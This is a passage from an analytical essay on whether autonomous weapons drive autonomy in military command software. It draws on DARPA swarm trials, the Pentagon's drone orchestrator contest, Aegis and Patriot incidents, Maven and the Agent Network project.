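The robots could also recognize targets easily because DARPA had put printed tags around the town. A robot that read a tag looked up whether it stood for a hostile fighter, a non-combatant or something else. On a real street, telling these apart is one of the hardest judgments in an attack, and a low workload doesn't show that an operator is making it well.

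DARPA set the mission and used its tags to define what counted as a high-value target. The team's planners laid out the phases, and the commander decided when to start them. The dispatcher picked the vehicles. The commander got around the fan-out limit by giving orders to groups, and the software mostly took over handling individual vehicles.

The exercise could not show who would decide how many losses to accept, because the drones could be revived and nobody had to weigh their loss against the objective. DARPA's scenario knocked out so many vehicles early on that a "medic" had to walk through the launch area and revive them with a Bluetooth device.

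### Software for drones that had not arrived

Through its Replicator program, the Pentagon set out in August 2023 to field several thousand inexpensive autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. In November 2024 the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, hired three companies to write software for them. According to Washington Technology's *DIU orders software to drive massive drone swarms* (2024), the companies were Anduril, L3Harris and Swarm Aero, and the unit's goal was "automated coordination of swarms of hundreds or thousands of uncrewed assets." Breaking Defense reported that 132 firms submitted 165 proposals for the three awards. C4ISRNet (2024) reported that a parallel project called ORIENT was meant to strengthen the communications behind the drones.

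The Pentagon ordered coordination software for the thousands of drones it expected Replicator to deliver. The software contracts came before most of the drones, but that timing doesn't show that the software developed independently of them. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that current and former officials put deliveries by the two-year deadline in the hundreds. The delivered systems were hard to integrate, according to *Wall Street Journal* reporting that Responsible Statecraft summarized.

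L3Harris (2024) called its prototype a "command-and-control system." As Australian doctrine defines the terms, most of what the company described is control, since the software would operate many vehicles at once. The Defense Innovation Unit asked for coordination, and a program can coordinate a thousand drones while people set their objectives, target values and limits. Coordination contracts do not determine whether people would enter those values themselves or accept the manufacturer's defaults.

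### Orders in plain English

In January 2026 the Pentagon went a step further with a contest to build an "orchestrator", software that would turn a commander's intent, spoken or written in ordinary language, into instructions for a whole fleet of drones, boats and ground vehicles from different makers. The Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) offered up to $100 million. DAWG is the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which partly continues Replicator's work, according to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*.

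Companies compete in increasingly difficult rounds and are eliminated if they fail one. ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* reports that evaluators test the entries live and check whether they reduce the operator's workload. Ten months after the launch, the Pentagon still planned to publish results only once the contest was over, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). So far, the contest is therefore evidence of what the Pentagon wants rather than of what the software can do.

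The contest appears to leave most command decisions to people. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who led the warfare group at the time, said people should express "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities," which cover most of what a commander decides. The sample orders in the contest guidance are even more modest. Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* quoted one that tells five numbered craft to line up "in echelon left." Another tells vehicles to hold position and save their batteries unless a threat crosses a certain line.

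The companies' division of work also seems to keep language models away from targeting. In one successful bid, Applied Intuition would supply the interface and Noda AI the software that controls the drones, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon’s drone swarm competition* (2026). An open-source OpenAI model would only translate spoken commands into digital instructions. Two people familiar with the plan said the model would have no role in weapons integration or targeting authority. DroneDJ (2026) reported that others close to the contest thought it critical to limit generative AI to translation.

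But translation can involve more judgment than it appears to. Suppose the commander at the river says, "The bridge matters most, but hit the radar if you can." The model has to turn this into numbers for the assignment program. If it gives the bridge 10 and the radar 6, one of the three drones goes to the radar. If it gives them 10 and 2, all three go to the bridge, because the bridge is then worth more than four times as much. Both translations are faithful to the commander's sentence, so the model's choice of numbers determines whether any drone attacks the radar, even though the model has no authority over targets.

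The remedy is to show the commander the resulting plan before the drones leave. Donovan insisted that the human must always understand what the system is doing and why, which would help if the commander has time to look. It would help less after launch, because a commander who loses the link can no longer correct a bad translation. The contest guidance requires orchestrators to work when communications come and go, and to show operators accurately when they are out of contact, "preventing false assumptions of control."

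The human role can be unclear even with four drones. On January 8, 2026, in an experiment called Swarm Forge, a leader drone and three expendable attack drones struck three simulated tanks within seconds. The narrator of the Pentagon's video said the leader would "identify what needs to be hit." Auterion, whose software coordinated the drones, told Breaking Defense that a human operator had designated the targets and left the details to the AI. By Auterion's account, the human also set the objective, and the software handled the timing and approach. The Pentagon's and Auterion's descriptions may both be accurate, if the human pointed out the tanks and the leader drone found them again.

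Some in the industry describe swarm software in more ambitious terms. Uncrewed Systems' *Swarm control* describes an orchestrator, Fury, that "manages timing and priorities," changes the vehicles' tasks as the situation develops, assesses the damage and issues "updated intent." That phrase may just mean new instructions, since the mission is the search for one vehicle and the software is supposed to keep the drones in line with the commander's objectives. A program that really updated the commander's intent would be taking over a much higher level of command.

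### A million drones, flown one at a time

The war in Ukraine suggests that armies can use large numbers of drones without automating their coordination. Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* (2026) reported that Ukraine sent more than a million drones to its frontline units in 2025 and that Ukrainian units operate them one at a time. With a pilot for every drone, officers and pilots can set the objective, choose between targets and decide when to stop. This is the general practice, and some units may well have gone further. TechRadar's *The Pentagon wants swarms of voice-controlled AI drones* called true military swarming "largely unproven in combat," which doesn't rule out that it has been tried.

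An operator's workload depends on how many drones are in the air at once, not how many are used in a year. A pilot who uses up two drones a day gets through 730 in a year, so roughly 1,400 pilots could use up a million. Crews also need rest, spotters and technicians, so the true figure would be several times higher, but this would still be an ordinary staffing problem for a large army at war. Purchase totals, including American ones, therefore exaggerate the need for swarm software. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*, reported plans to buy about 60,000 small drones from the winners of one competition.

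The Pentagon says it wants an orchestrator so that its drones need fewer people to run them. Defense One described commanders who can't spare a soldier for every drone, and the Defense Innovation Unit wrote of its autonomous systems, "As this arsenal grows, so does the need" for an orchestrator. This is close to the evidence we would expect if staffing costs pushed militaries from autonomous weapons toward autonomous command. An agency may also cite a growing arsenal to justify software it wanted anyway, but under Replicator the Pentagon signed software contracts specifically to coordinate the drones it was buying.

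Researchers were working on swarms long before the Pentagon had thousands of drones to coordinate. DARPA started OFFSET in 2017, six years before Replicator, and the US Navy was already experimenting with groups of robot boats more than a decade ago. Buying drones in bulk made the military urgently want software to coordinate them, which until then had been a research topic. So the weapons did affect the software, but by less than they would have to for the step-by-step view to be right.

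The demand also has not reached far up the chain of command. In the river crossing example, software would do the job of the officer directing the drones, who decides which drone goes to which vehicle and what to do when some are lost. It would also make part of the choice between the bridge and the radar, when an order is vague or the link fails. In none of these programs would software decide whether to attack the crossing at all. The intended users are also fairly junior. OFFSET was meant for small infantry units, and Breaking Defense described the orchestrator as something any servicemember could use without special training.

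Many swarms would be more likely than one large swarm to put pressure on higher headquarters. During the last days at Fort Campbell, DARPA had two teams run their swarms at the same time. Each team had half of the town, a division set by the exercise rather than by the software. A brigade with twenty swarms would need many more such boundaries and would have to redraw them as the fighting moved. If its staff could not keep up, the brigade might next hand software the job of assigning areas and targets to whole swarms.

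## In past automation, which came first?

If autonomy in weapons causes autonomy in command, weapons that choose their own targets should have appeared before software that directs battles, and armies should have wanted the software because of the weapons. Six systems from before 2015 can be used to test this.

| System | Date | What the software did | What people decided | Did autonomous weapons come first? |
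|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE, air defense of the United States | Late 1950s | Tracked aircraft and showed which defenses could reach them | Which aircraft to attack, and with what | No, only homing weapons |
| Aegis, air defense of US warships | Early 1980s | Tracked and ranked threats, and could fire at them | Operating mode, priorities and limits | The two arrived together |
| Patriot, US Army air defense | 1984 | Much the same, for a battery on land | Operating mode and limits | The two arrived together |
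| Perimeter, Soviet nuclear command | Mid-1980s, reportedly | Checked for signs of a nuclear attack | Whether to switch it on and, probably, whether to launch | Yes, but with no known link |
| DART, US military logistics | 1990–91 | Scheduled the transport of troops and equipment | What to send, and why | Yes, but with no known link |
| Deep Green, US research on army planning | 2008 to the early 2010s | Was meant to simulate plans and predict how they would unfold | Which plan to follow | Yes, but with no known link |

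### Air defense by computer

SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, took in reports from radars around the edge of the continental United States and turned them into tracks, each representing a reported target. It then showed operators which defenses were close enough to intercept, and the operators gave the order. Later it could send updates directly to the firing units, with no person in between. This account comes from *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a paper from CNAS, a Washington think tank that favors keeping such weapons available.

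SAGE did battle management, the same kind of work as matching drones to trucks at the river crossing. American forces already had weapons that steered themselves, such as the Fido torpedo, which first saw combat in May 1943 and homed in on the sound of German submarines. But CNAS treats Fido as semi-autonomous because people chose the target. The earliest autonomous weapon that CNAS dates is CAPTOR, a seabed mine from 1979 that listened for submarines and released a torpedo at a hostile one. By that dating, battle management software came about twenty years before a weapon that picked its own target.

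The reason for building SAGE also fits poorly with the step-by-step view. CNAS traces the automation of air defense to the kamikaze raids off Okinawa in 1945 and then to the fear of atomic bombers. Human pilots flew all of those aircraft. The defenders were overloaded by the speed and number of enemy planes, not by autonomy in their own weapons.

In 1956 the US Navy began work on a smaller version of SAGE for its task forces. Anti-ship missiles then made the problem worse. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a study of air-defense systems, describes the alarm among navies after Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat with such missiles in 1967. Aegis, which the US Navy developed in the 1970s, combined tracking, battle management and firing in one system that the Navy describes as covering everything "from detection to kill."

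P. W. Singer's book *Wired for War* (2009) lists four Aegis settings. In semi-automatic mode, operators decide what to shoot at and when. In "automatic special," they set priorities, such as bombers before fighters, and the computer works out how to apply them. In automatic mode, the system keeps people informed but can work without them. In "casualty" mode, it does whatever it calculates will keep the ship from being hit. Even then, the computer can't change the objective to sailing home or putting another ship first.

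### Four minutes on the Vincennes

On July 3, 1988, the USS Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. The captain, rather than an automatic system, made the decision to fire, four minutes after the airliner appeared on his ship's radar and while the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats. The Navy had also loosened its rules for opening fire after Iraqi missiles killed 37 sailors on the USS Stark the year before.

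The crew had mistaken the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter and told the captain that it was descending, although the ship's own displays showed it climbing. Bode and Watts attribute this partly to a change of label. Aegis had first given the airliner the track number 4474 and then automatically replaced it with 4131, the number another American ship was using. The old number went to a US Navy plane landing on an aircraft carrier. Anyone who asked about 4474 would have received readings from the wrong aircraft, and the captain did not know about the change.

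The frigate USS Sides was nearby and had the same radar data, but not Aegis. Its captain concluded that the plane was not behaving like a combat aircraft and did not fire. This suggests that Aegis may have influenced the decision to fire, but the ships also differed in other ways, including their captains, and one comparison can't show that Aegis was the cause.

The Pentagon's investigation found that Aegis had "performed as designed" and that stress had probably affected the crew. Analysts have used the accident to argue for both more and less automation. CNAS blames mental overload and suggests that better automation for combining the data might have prevented the disaster. Bode and Watts put more weight on how people and complex machines work together, and doubt that training or better displays can fully solve the problem.

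The trouble arose in the battle-management software, which numbered and displayed the tracks and helped to shape what the human believed. The missiles fired only on a human order, so an army could ban automatic firing altogether and still have this problem.

### How Patriot's exception became routine

A typical Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and several launchers, according to *Patriot*, an entry in the think tank CSIS's guide to missiles. In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only if an operator authorizes it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

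*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) is the best inside account of how the Army used these modes. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot on and off for more than 35 years, recalls asking an engineer at the main contractor where the automatic mode had come from. The engineer said the company had adapted it from Safeguard, a system the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s to shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. Once people approved the start of an engagement, Safeguard's computer mostly ran the battle.

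If the engineer was right, Patriot, an ordinary battlefield weapon, took its most autonomous feature from Safeguard, a strategic nuclear defense system. That would be the opposite of the order in the step-by-step view. However, Safeguard was strategic because of what was at stake. Its software only chose how to intercept missiles and did not set national objectives.

Safeguard would have fought at the edge of space, where there was little it could mistake for a target. Patriot operates lower, in airspace it shares with friendly and civilian aircraft. When the Army first fielded Patriot in January 1984, it instructed crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because Iraq's Scud missiles left too little time for people to manage each step of an interception. According to official figures, Patriot destroyed 79% of the Scuds fired at Saudi Arabia and 40% of those fired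 at Israel, but Bode and Watts note that a congressional report put the true figure below 9%.

The Army nevertheless came home confident in automatic mode. It then reduced the training and experience of Patriot crews, although Hawley had warned about the dangers of relying on automation in an unpublished 1992 paper. This is a real slippery slope, because an exception the Army made for an emergency became routine after a success that may have been mostly imaginary.

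In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed its two crew. The software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the jet did not answer the battery's electronic friend-or-foe query. The British inquiry found that the software's criteria covered many such missiles from around the world, when they should have reflected the threat from Iraq. The battery's crew, who had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, had about a minute to decide and chose to fire.

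Commanders responded by putting launchers on standby, so that batteries could stay in automatic mode but not fire. On April 2, radar interference created a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battalion ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says the officer only wanted to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The missile searched for a target that did not exist, found a US Navy F-18 instead and killed its pilot.

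These accidents show two ways of losing control. The crew that shot down the Tornado decided to fire, but had little basis for disagreeing with the software. In the F-18 case, nobody decided to fire, because the officer did not know, or had forgotten, what his order would set off. Hawley's account is largely personal, and he had an interest in showing that his old prediction was right. But the British inquiry and a review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, also criticized how crews learned to trust the system.

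Afterwards, the Air Force took away Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defense, and gave the decision to its own controllers. Hawley wrote in 2017 that the restriction was still in place. The arrangement was too slow for many ballistic missiles, so it weakened the defense against them. Armed forces can reverse this kind of delegation, as the Air Force did here by moving the decision to a human at a higher level.

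### Did practice lower the standard?

Bode and Watts argue that decades of using air defense systems have created an unspoken norm under which a very small human role counts as enough. They cataloged 28 systems, used by at least sixty states, and examined four that had shot down airliners or friendly aircraft.

Their argument depends on the claim that approval means little when time is short, as it would be for an operator with too many drones. Several of the short-range systems in the catalog reportedly take only about six seconds to fire after detecting a target.

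The best evidence for a lower standard comes from opponents of autonomous weapons. In 2020 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty on these weapons, wrote that Israel's Iron Dome and the Phalanx gun on warships "seem to function within the bounds of meaningful human control" because they work within tight limits, attack munitions rather than people, and let a human override them. If even the campaigners accept these systems, governments are unlikely to demand more. American law also leaves room for a lower standard. Since 1987 it has required an "affirmative human decision" before missile defenses use lethal force, but it doesn't define the phrase. Hawley says developers and users consider the requirement met if there is "a warm body at the system's control station."

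The study is weaker on how far the standard has fallen. It relies on public sources, including manufacturers' advertising, and Bode and Watts call the catalog's entries indicative. Rules of engagement are mostly secret, so the catalog is a better guide to what the systems can do than to how crews use them. The detailed case studies all concern disasters. Two are the shootdowns of airliners over Ukraine in 2014 and Iran in 2020, and Bode and Watts do not establish whether the system was in automatic mode in either case. They published the study with the campaign group Drone Wars UK and support a new treaty. These limits don't undermine their finding that people lost real control over particular engagements, but a claim that governments' expectations fell needs evidence of what those governments expected before.

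Sauer (2021) reports in *Stepping back from the brink* that some states at the United Nations talks wanted to classify air defense systems such as Phalanx as "automatic," so that a discussion of autonomous weapons would not cover them. This supports Bode and Watts's argument, because it let the use of these systems continue without much scrutiny. But it also limits their use as a precedent, because a government that says Phalanx has nothing to do with autonomy can't easily cite it as a reason to let software plan a campaign.

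Automated air defense has spread to at least 89 countries. Its software has become faster and can handle more kinds of target, including ballistic missiles, which Aegis gained the ability to intercept in 2005. But the software still decides only how to defend what people assign it. Commanders choose where to put a Patriot battery and which city or base it protects, and governments decide whether to fight the war.

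### Three systems with other origins

Perimeter, which Western writers often call the "Dead Hand," came closer to strategic command than any of the other systems. Much of what outsiders know about it comes from Bruce Blair, a former US missile officer who described it publicly in 1993, and from former Soviet insiders such as Colonel Valery Yarynich. By their accounts, Soviet leaders could switch it on in a crisis. It then used sensors to detect signs of nuclear explosions and checked whether the military leadership could still communicate. If the leaders had gone silent after an attack, authority passed to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could launch rockets that would fly over the country and broadcast the order to fire the remaining nuclear missiles.

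Yarynich said that those officers made the final decision. Other reports describe a machine that could retaliate by itself, but David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand* (2009) says that the Soviets considered such a design and rejected it. Outsiders cannot inspect Perimeter, so its exact functions remain uncertain. On either account, its purpose was to make retaliation possible after an American strike had killed the leadership. The software checked whether conditions that people had set in advance were true, not whether retaliation was wise. The Soviet navy had guns with automatic modes by 1979, but nothing in these accounts connects them to Perimeter.

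DART, the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool, grew out of a logistics problem. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the United States had to move an army to Saudi Arabia, and each delayed ship or change of priority upset the rest of the schedule. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence* says that DART handled up to 50,000 vehicles, people and pieces of cargo at a time, and produced plans in hours that would otherwise have taken weeks. DARPA, which funded it, claimed that DART alone repaid thirty years of spending on AI. The agency had an interest in saying so, but the claim suggests how useful the tool was.

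DART planned how to get units to the Gulf after people had decided which units should go. This influenced command, because a general can't attack with a division that hasn't arrived. But DART was not command-level autonomy, and its users would have had the same transport problem if none of the weapons being shipped had been automated.

DARPA's Deep Green, which began in 2008, was more ambitious. A commander would sketch a plan on a digital map and explain it aloud, and software would turn the sketch into detailed orders for simulated units. A simulator called Blitzkrieg would then play out many possible futures. During the real operation, a program called Crystal Ball would compare events with these futures, estimate which were becoming likely, and tell the commander when to prepare another option. The commander would still choose, but the software would influence which options they considered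 and when.

DARPA ended the program in the early 2010s without fielding the whole system. Its reasons are not well documented. The sketching tool, which recorded a human's plan, survived as a separate product called Sketch-Thru-Plan. The battle prediction software did not reach headquarters as DARPA had imagined.

### Weak computers or a real limit?

Technology may explain much of this. Tolk and Kunde (2010), in *Decision Support Systems*, summarize German army studies from around 2000 on what a simulation would need before a headquarters could rely on it. It would need adequate models of everything relevant, from reconnaissance to losses, as well as simulated commanders who gave sensible orders, reliable data, and a way to load the current situation automatically from the headquarters' own systems. At the time, those systems mostly could not exchange information without special connections.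 Deep Green would have faced all these problems.

Air defense is easier to automate than command, because a radar measures a target's height, speed and direction directly. Even so, the Patriot system mistook a jet for a missile. Software that made this kind of error could not be relied on to infer an enemy general's intentions, which no sensor measures directly.

Tolk and Kunde also sort decisions by how far machines can take them over. In a simple decision, "to know is to decide," and a computer can do it. In an automatable decision, people choose in advance what to do once a missing fact becomes known. Complex decisions belong to the commander, and machines may only support them. Tolk and Kunde set this last limit by definition, and they offer no test that would show where the boundary lies or whether better software could move it. More usefully, they observe that the available tools worked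 best on routine, well-defined problems, while commanders most needed help with unique ones. DART succeeded on problems of the routine kind, whereas Deep Green took on the unique kind.

Weak technology can't be the whole explanation, because armed forces also turned down automation that worked. After the 1991 war, the United States developed LOCAAS, a small flying weapon that could search 62 square miles for missile launchers and attack them by itself. CNAS says it passed its tests, but Pentagon leaders never fielded it because they feared it would hit the wrong targets. Patriot had an automatic mode for years before the Army wanted crews to use it. Crews began to rely on it when Scuds left them no time. Commanders planning a campaign rarely faced such a deadline.

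Weak software may also explain why attempts to automate planning failed, but it doesn't explain why people tried. If automating air defense had led militaries to automate command, even the failed attempts should show signs of it, such as staffs asking for planning software because they could not keep up with their Patriot batteries. Instead, the Soviets turned to automation because they feared losing their leaders, American logisticians because they had too much to ship, and DARPA because it wanted to improve how army staffs plan. These motives are evidence against the step-by-step view, and better computers would not have changed them.

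Patriot's record is not decisive, because air defense is an unusually contained form of fighting. A Patriot battery waits for attackers, shoots them down, and goes back to waiting. Drones that attack may open a gap in the enemy's line, and headquarters then has to decide quickly whether to send troops through it. Patriot's four decades of use therefore provide little evidence of how a staff would cope with hundreds of such gaps. Technical limits have also become a weaker explanation since Project Maven, the Pentagon's effort to apply machine learning to intelligence, began in 2017. The software that followed is thus a fairer test of whether automation stopped short of campaign decisions only because computers were not good enough.

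## Do different offices and doctrines carry command-level AI?

If the separate-track view is right, headquarters would be getting AI even if a person still flew every drone. Staffs would be buying the software for their own reasons, with their own money and under their own doctrine. The Pentagon's recent contracts, memos and budget requests fit this view well on where the software came from and what it is for, but less well on who runs it and who pays.

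### From drone video to headquarters software

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017, under then deputy defense secretary Bob Work, to apply machine learning to video from surveillance drones. Google, the first technology partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. The data-analysis company Palantir took over and built a much broader product, the Maven Smart System. According to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, the system combines more than 150 sources of data, including satellite images, radar and intercepted signals. The software outlines possible targets in yellow, and friendly forces and no-strike zones in blue. A tool called the AI Asset Tasking Recommender then proposes which weapon should attack which target.

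Matching weapons to targets is battle management, so Maven has grown from an intelligence tool into one that helps direct a fight. This change did not depend on autonomous weapons. People flew the surveillance drones, and software can match a howitzer or a piloted jet to a target as well as it can match a drone. Drones did help create the demand for Maven by filming more video than analysts could watch.

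Maven's funding has grown quickly. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reports that in May 2024 the Pentagon gave Palantir a five-year, $480 million contract to bring the system to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations in a region or a field such as space. A year later the department raised the contract's ceiling to $1.3 billion. In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make Maven a program of record by September 30, which would give it its own line in the Pentagon's multi-year budget plan. The $13 billion that the Tom's Hardware headline attributes to Maven is roughly the Pentagon's whole 2026 request for AI and autonomy, most of which is for uncrewed vehicles.

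Maven had more than 100,000 users in September 2026, up from about 50,000 in January, according to James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official cited in Harper (2026), *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. Tom's Hardware reported just over 20,000 "active" users in the spring, so the counts probably use different definitions. Mazol linked the growth to Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran. Neither he nor Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credited autonomous weapons. Stanley said Maven had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days.

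That campaign also suggests how command-level autonomy could grow out of intelligence work. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who headed the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said in March that Maven could generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. He was speaking at Palantir's own conference, and his figure may be a peak rate. Even at a tenth of that rate, Maven could recommend 2,400 targets a day, about seven times as many as US forces struck on an average day of the campaign.

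When a force has far more targets than it can strike, someone has to decide thousands of times which comes first, such as a bridge or a radar. A staff that can't keep up may let software rank the targets, and that ranking would set the force's priorities. The step-by-step view predicts this kind of overload, but here the cause would be a program that finds targets rather than a weapon that chooses them.

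Review time could shrink in the same way. Using Maven, about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps reportedly matched the targeting output of a 2,000-person cell from the 2003 Iraq war. If 20 people had to check 1,000 recommendations an hour, each would have 72 seconds per recommendation. Approvals could therefore become rushed even if a human pilot flew every aircraft and released every bomb.

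Maven is now spreading into work that has little to do with targets. Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, reported that a license effective October 1 opened the system to every Marine command, and that Marines now file their situation reports through it. It also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting, according to Edwards (2026) in *Cameron Stanley*. Stanley told the audience at Harper's conference that his job was "no longer just the tactical use cases." He wanted to connect supply data back to the factories so the Pentagon could prepare for a fight lasting 90 or 180 days. DART addressed part of this problem in 1990. If one system holds both the target list and the ammunition forecast, a general can use it to plan a campaign for reasons that may have nothing to do with drones.

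### Seven projects and one AI office

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the military to become an "AI-first" force. His strategy memo for the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, set up seven "Pace-Setting Projects."

| Project | Area | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Warfighting | Test new ways of fighting with and against AI-enabled systems |
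| Agent Network | Warfighting | Develop AI agents for battle management and decision support |
| Ender's Foundry | Warfighting | Improve simulations |
| Open Arsenal | Intelligence | Turn technical intelligence into weapons within hours |
| Project Grant | Intelligence | Change how the United States deters its adversaries |
| GenAI.mil | Administration and general use | Give commercial AI models to three million personnel |
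| Enterprise Agents | Administration and general use | Use AI agents to change office work |

Agent Network is the project most directly about command. Ender's Foundry could also matter, because simulated campaigns might supply some of the practice that real campaigns can't. Project Grant concerns the highest level of command, since deterrence depends on what other governments intend. But Hegseth described its aim as "dynamic pressure with interpretable results," which is too vague to tell whether software would recommend anything to a national leader.

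Swarms and command agents therefore have separate projects, and Hegseth gave each project its own leader and a sponsoring organization. The separation is much weaker at the next level up, where the Pentagon's AI office, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), runs both Swarm Forge and Agent Network. Feinberg's March memo also moved oversight of Maven from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency to the CDAO. Stanley, who leads the CDAO, once ran Project Maven. The Pentagon renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026, but Executive Gov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* reported that its programs would continue unchanged.

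The budgets are harder to separate. Hegseth's memo gives no sum for any of the seven projects and says they will draw on existing AI programs, money from the One Big Beautiful Bill and a reserve for urgent work. The 2026 budget request put $13.4 billion for autonomy and AI under a single heading, which covered drones, robot boats and supporting software, according to MeriTalk's *DoD Moves CDAO Under Research, Engineering Arm*. Maven's contract is the clearest exception because it pays for headquarters software, not vehicles.

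Hegseth's reasons fit the separate-track view better than his budget does. He cited the rapid progress of commercial AI and a race with adversaries, and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." He did not argue that the military needed AI agents in headquarters because it had bought too many drones to manage. That argument would have been evidence for the slope driven by cost. Its absence is only mild evidence against that slope, because the six-page memo barely explains why any single project is needed.

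Companies that sell planning software also tend to begin with how slowly military staffs work. In *Securing America's Decision Advantage* (2026), Tadross and Jonker of Scale AI, which is developing planning agents for the Pentagon, complain that military planning has hardly changed since Napoleon's time and that a major plan takes two years to write. They propose agents that would test a plan by running thousands of simulations overnight. They have a product to sell, but the problem they describe would exist even in an army with no autonomous weapons. They also argue that sensors now produce more data than people can handle, which is the problem Maven was first meant to solve.

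### What Agent Network leaves to commanders

The Pentagon announced Agent Network on June 25, 2026. Its AI office leads the project in partnership with the US commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe. Agent Network is built on Palantir's command-and-control software, which also underlies Maven, and Lumbra, a younger company, supplies software for coordinating the agents. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds."

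MeriTalk reported that the agents would also recommend courses of action and speed up tasks that people now coordinate by hand across several systems. The first uses would be military decision-making and "predictive targeting." The Pentagon wants to offer the agents through one common network so that each unit does not have to build its own.

Commanders formally make every decision, so Agent Network's official description makes it a decision-support system with no command-level autonomy. But the agents' work affects what the commander decides.

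Suppose the agents scan the division's reports and detect trucks waiting at the river. A few seconds later, the commander sees three options: destroy the bridge, destroy the radar or hit the trucks. The army will need the bridge for its own advance next week, but the agents don't have access to that plan, so they don't list leaving the bridge intact as an option. The commander could still think of it, but that depends on how much time there is and whether anyone on the staff still reads the plans the agents missed.

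Human staffs also miss things when they filter what reaches a general. A commander can question a colonel about the plans the staff rejected, and well-designed software might allow the same. The danger is greater if the staff shrinks because agents do its work, since fewer people would then know enough to notice a missing option. The announcement promises testing and oversight but does not explain how evaluators would measure the quality of an option. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, noted continuing concerns about the power and governance of such agents.

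Officials also describe the human role in two ways. The announcement says commanders remain in charge of every decision. MeriTalk's summary of the department's account puts people in "supervisory roles," which could mean that they watch the agents work and step in when something looks wrong. Supervision may be enough for gathering reports, but when the task is choosing what a division attacks, the AI is providing decision support if commanders decide and has command-level autonomy if they only supervise.

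Some officers would rather treat AI agents as subordinates than as tools. *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, published in War on the Rocks, proposes giving agents missions under human commanders, who would own all the risk. The idea comes from mission command, not from the rules for autonomous weapons. However, its author's main experience is with agents that search for cheap computer hardware, where a wrong decision does little harm.

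### A new command for drones

In the name Autonomous Warfare Command, "command" means a military organization, not software that commands armies. Hegseth announced it on September 30, 2026, as the military's 12th combatant command (Peniston 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). National Law Review's *Understanding the President’s FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War* reported that in the spring he had wanted a lower-ranking "sub-unified" command.

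The command's approved mission is mostly about producing drones and keeping them in service. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes the mission from a November 30 memo. The command is to work with industry to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and win "the cost exchange" by destroying things that cost more than the drones. The mission does not give software a part in setting objectives or priorities. It includes delivering "persistent combat power," which leaves room for the command to take a larger part in operations later.

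The memo also sets a timetable:

- By December 4, 2026, the leaders of the project would send guidance to the force and direct the services to create careers in robotics.
- By December 31, they would consult Congress about the new command's powers, which include buying equipment somewhat as the Army or Navy does.
- By January 7, 2027, the Pentagon would send the president its choice of commander.
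- By October 1, 2027, the command would be ready for its first operations.

Congress must pass a law to create a new combatant command of this kind. If it does not do so in time, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has, according to the memo. Myers and Tucker (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each service will also set up its own component of the command.

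| | Agent Network | Autonomous Warfare Command |
|---|---|---|
| Main product | Options for commanders | Drones and the people to run them |
| Who is responsible | The Pentagon's AI office, with three regional commands | A new four-star headquarters |
| Main users | Staffs and commanders | Forces that fight with uncrewed vehicles |
| Status in late 2026 | Announced in June and in development | First operations due by October 2027 |

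The Pentagon's division of this work is the best institutional evidence that autonomy in weapons and autonomy in command are developing separately. It is building its largest organization for autonomous weapons around the supply of vehicles, while another office develops the software that advises commanders. It also announced Agent Network three months before the drone command. If command software grew out of autonomous weapons, we would expect the same organization to ask for both, or the drone command to come first and then find that it needed planning agents.

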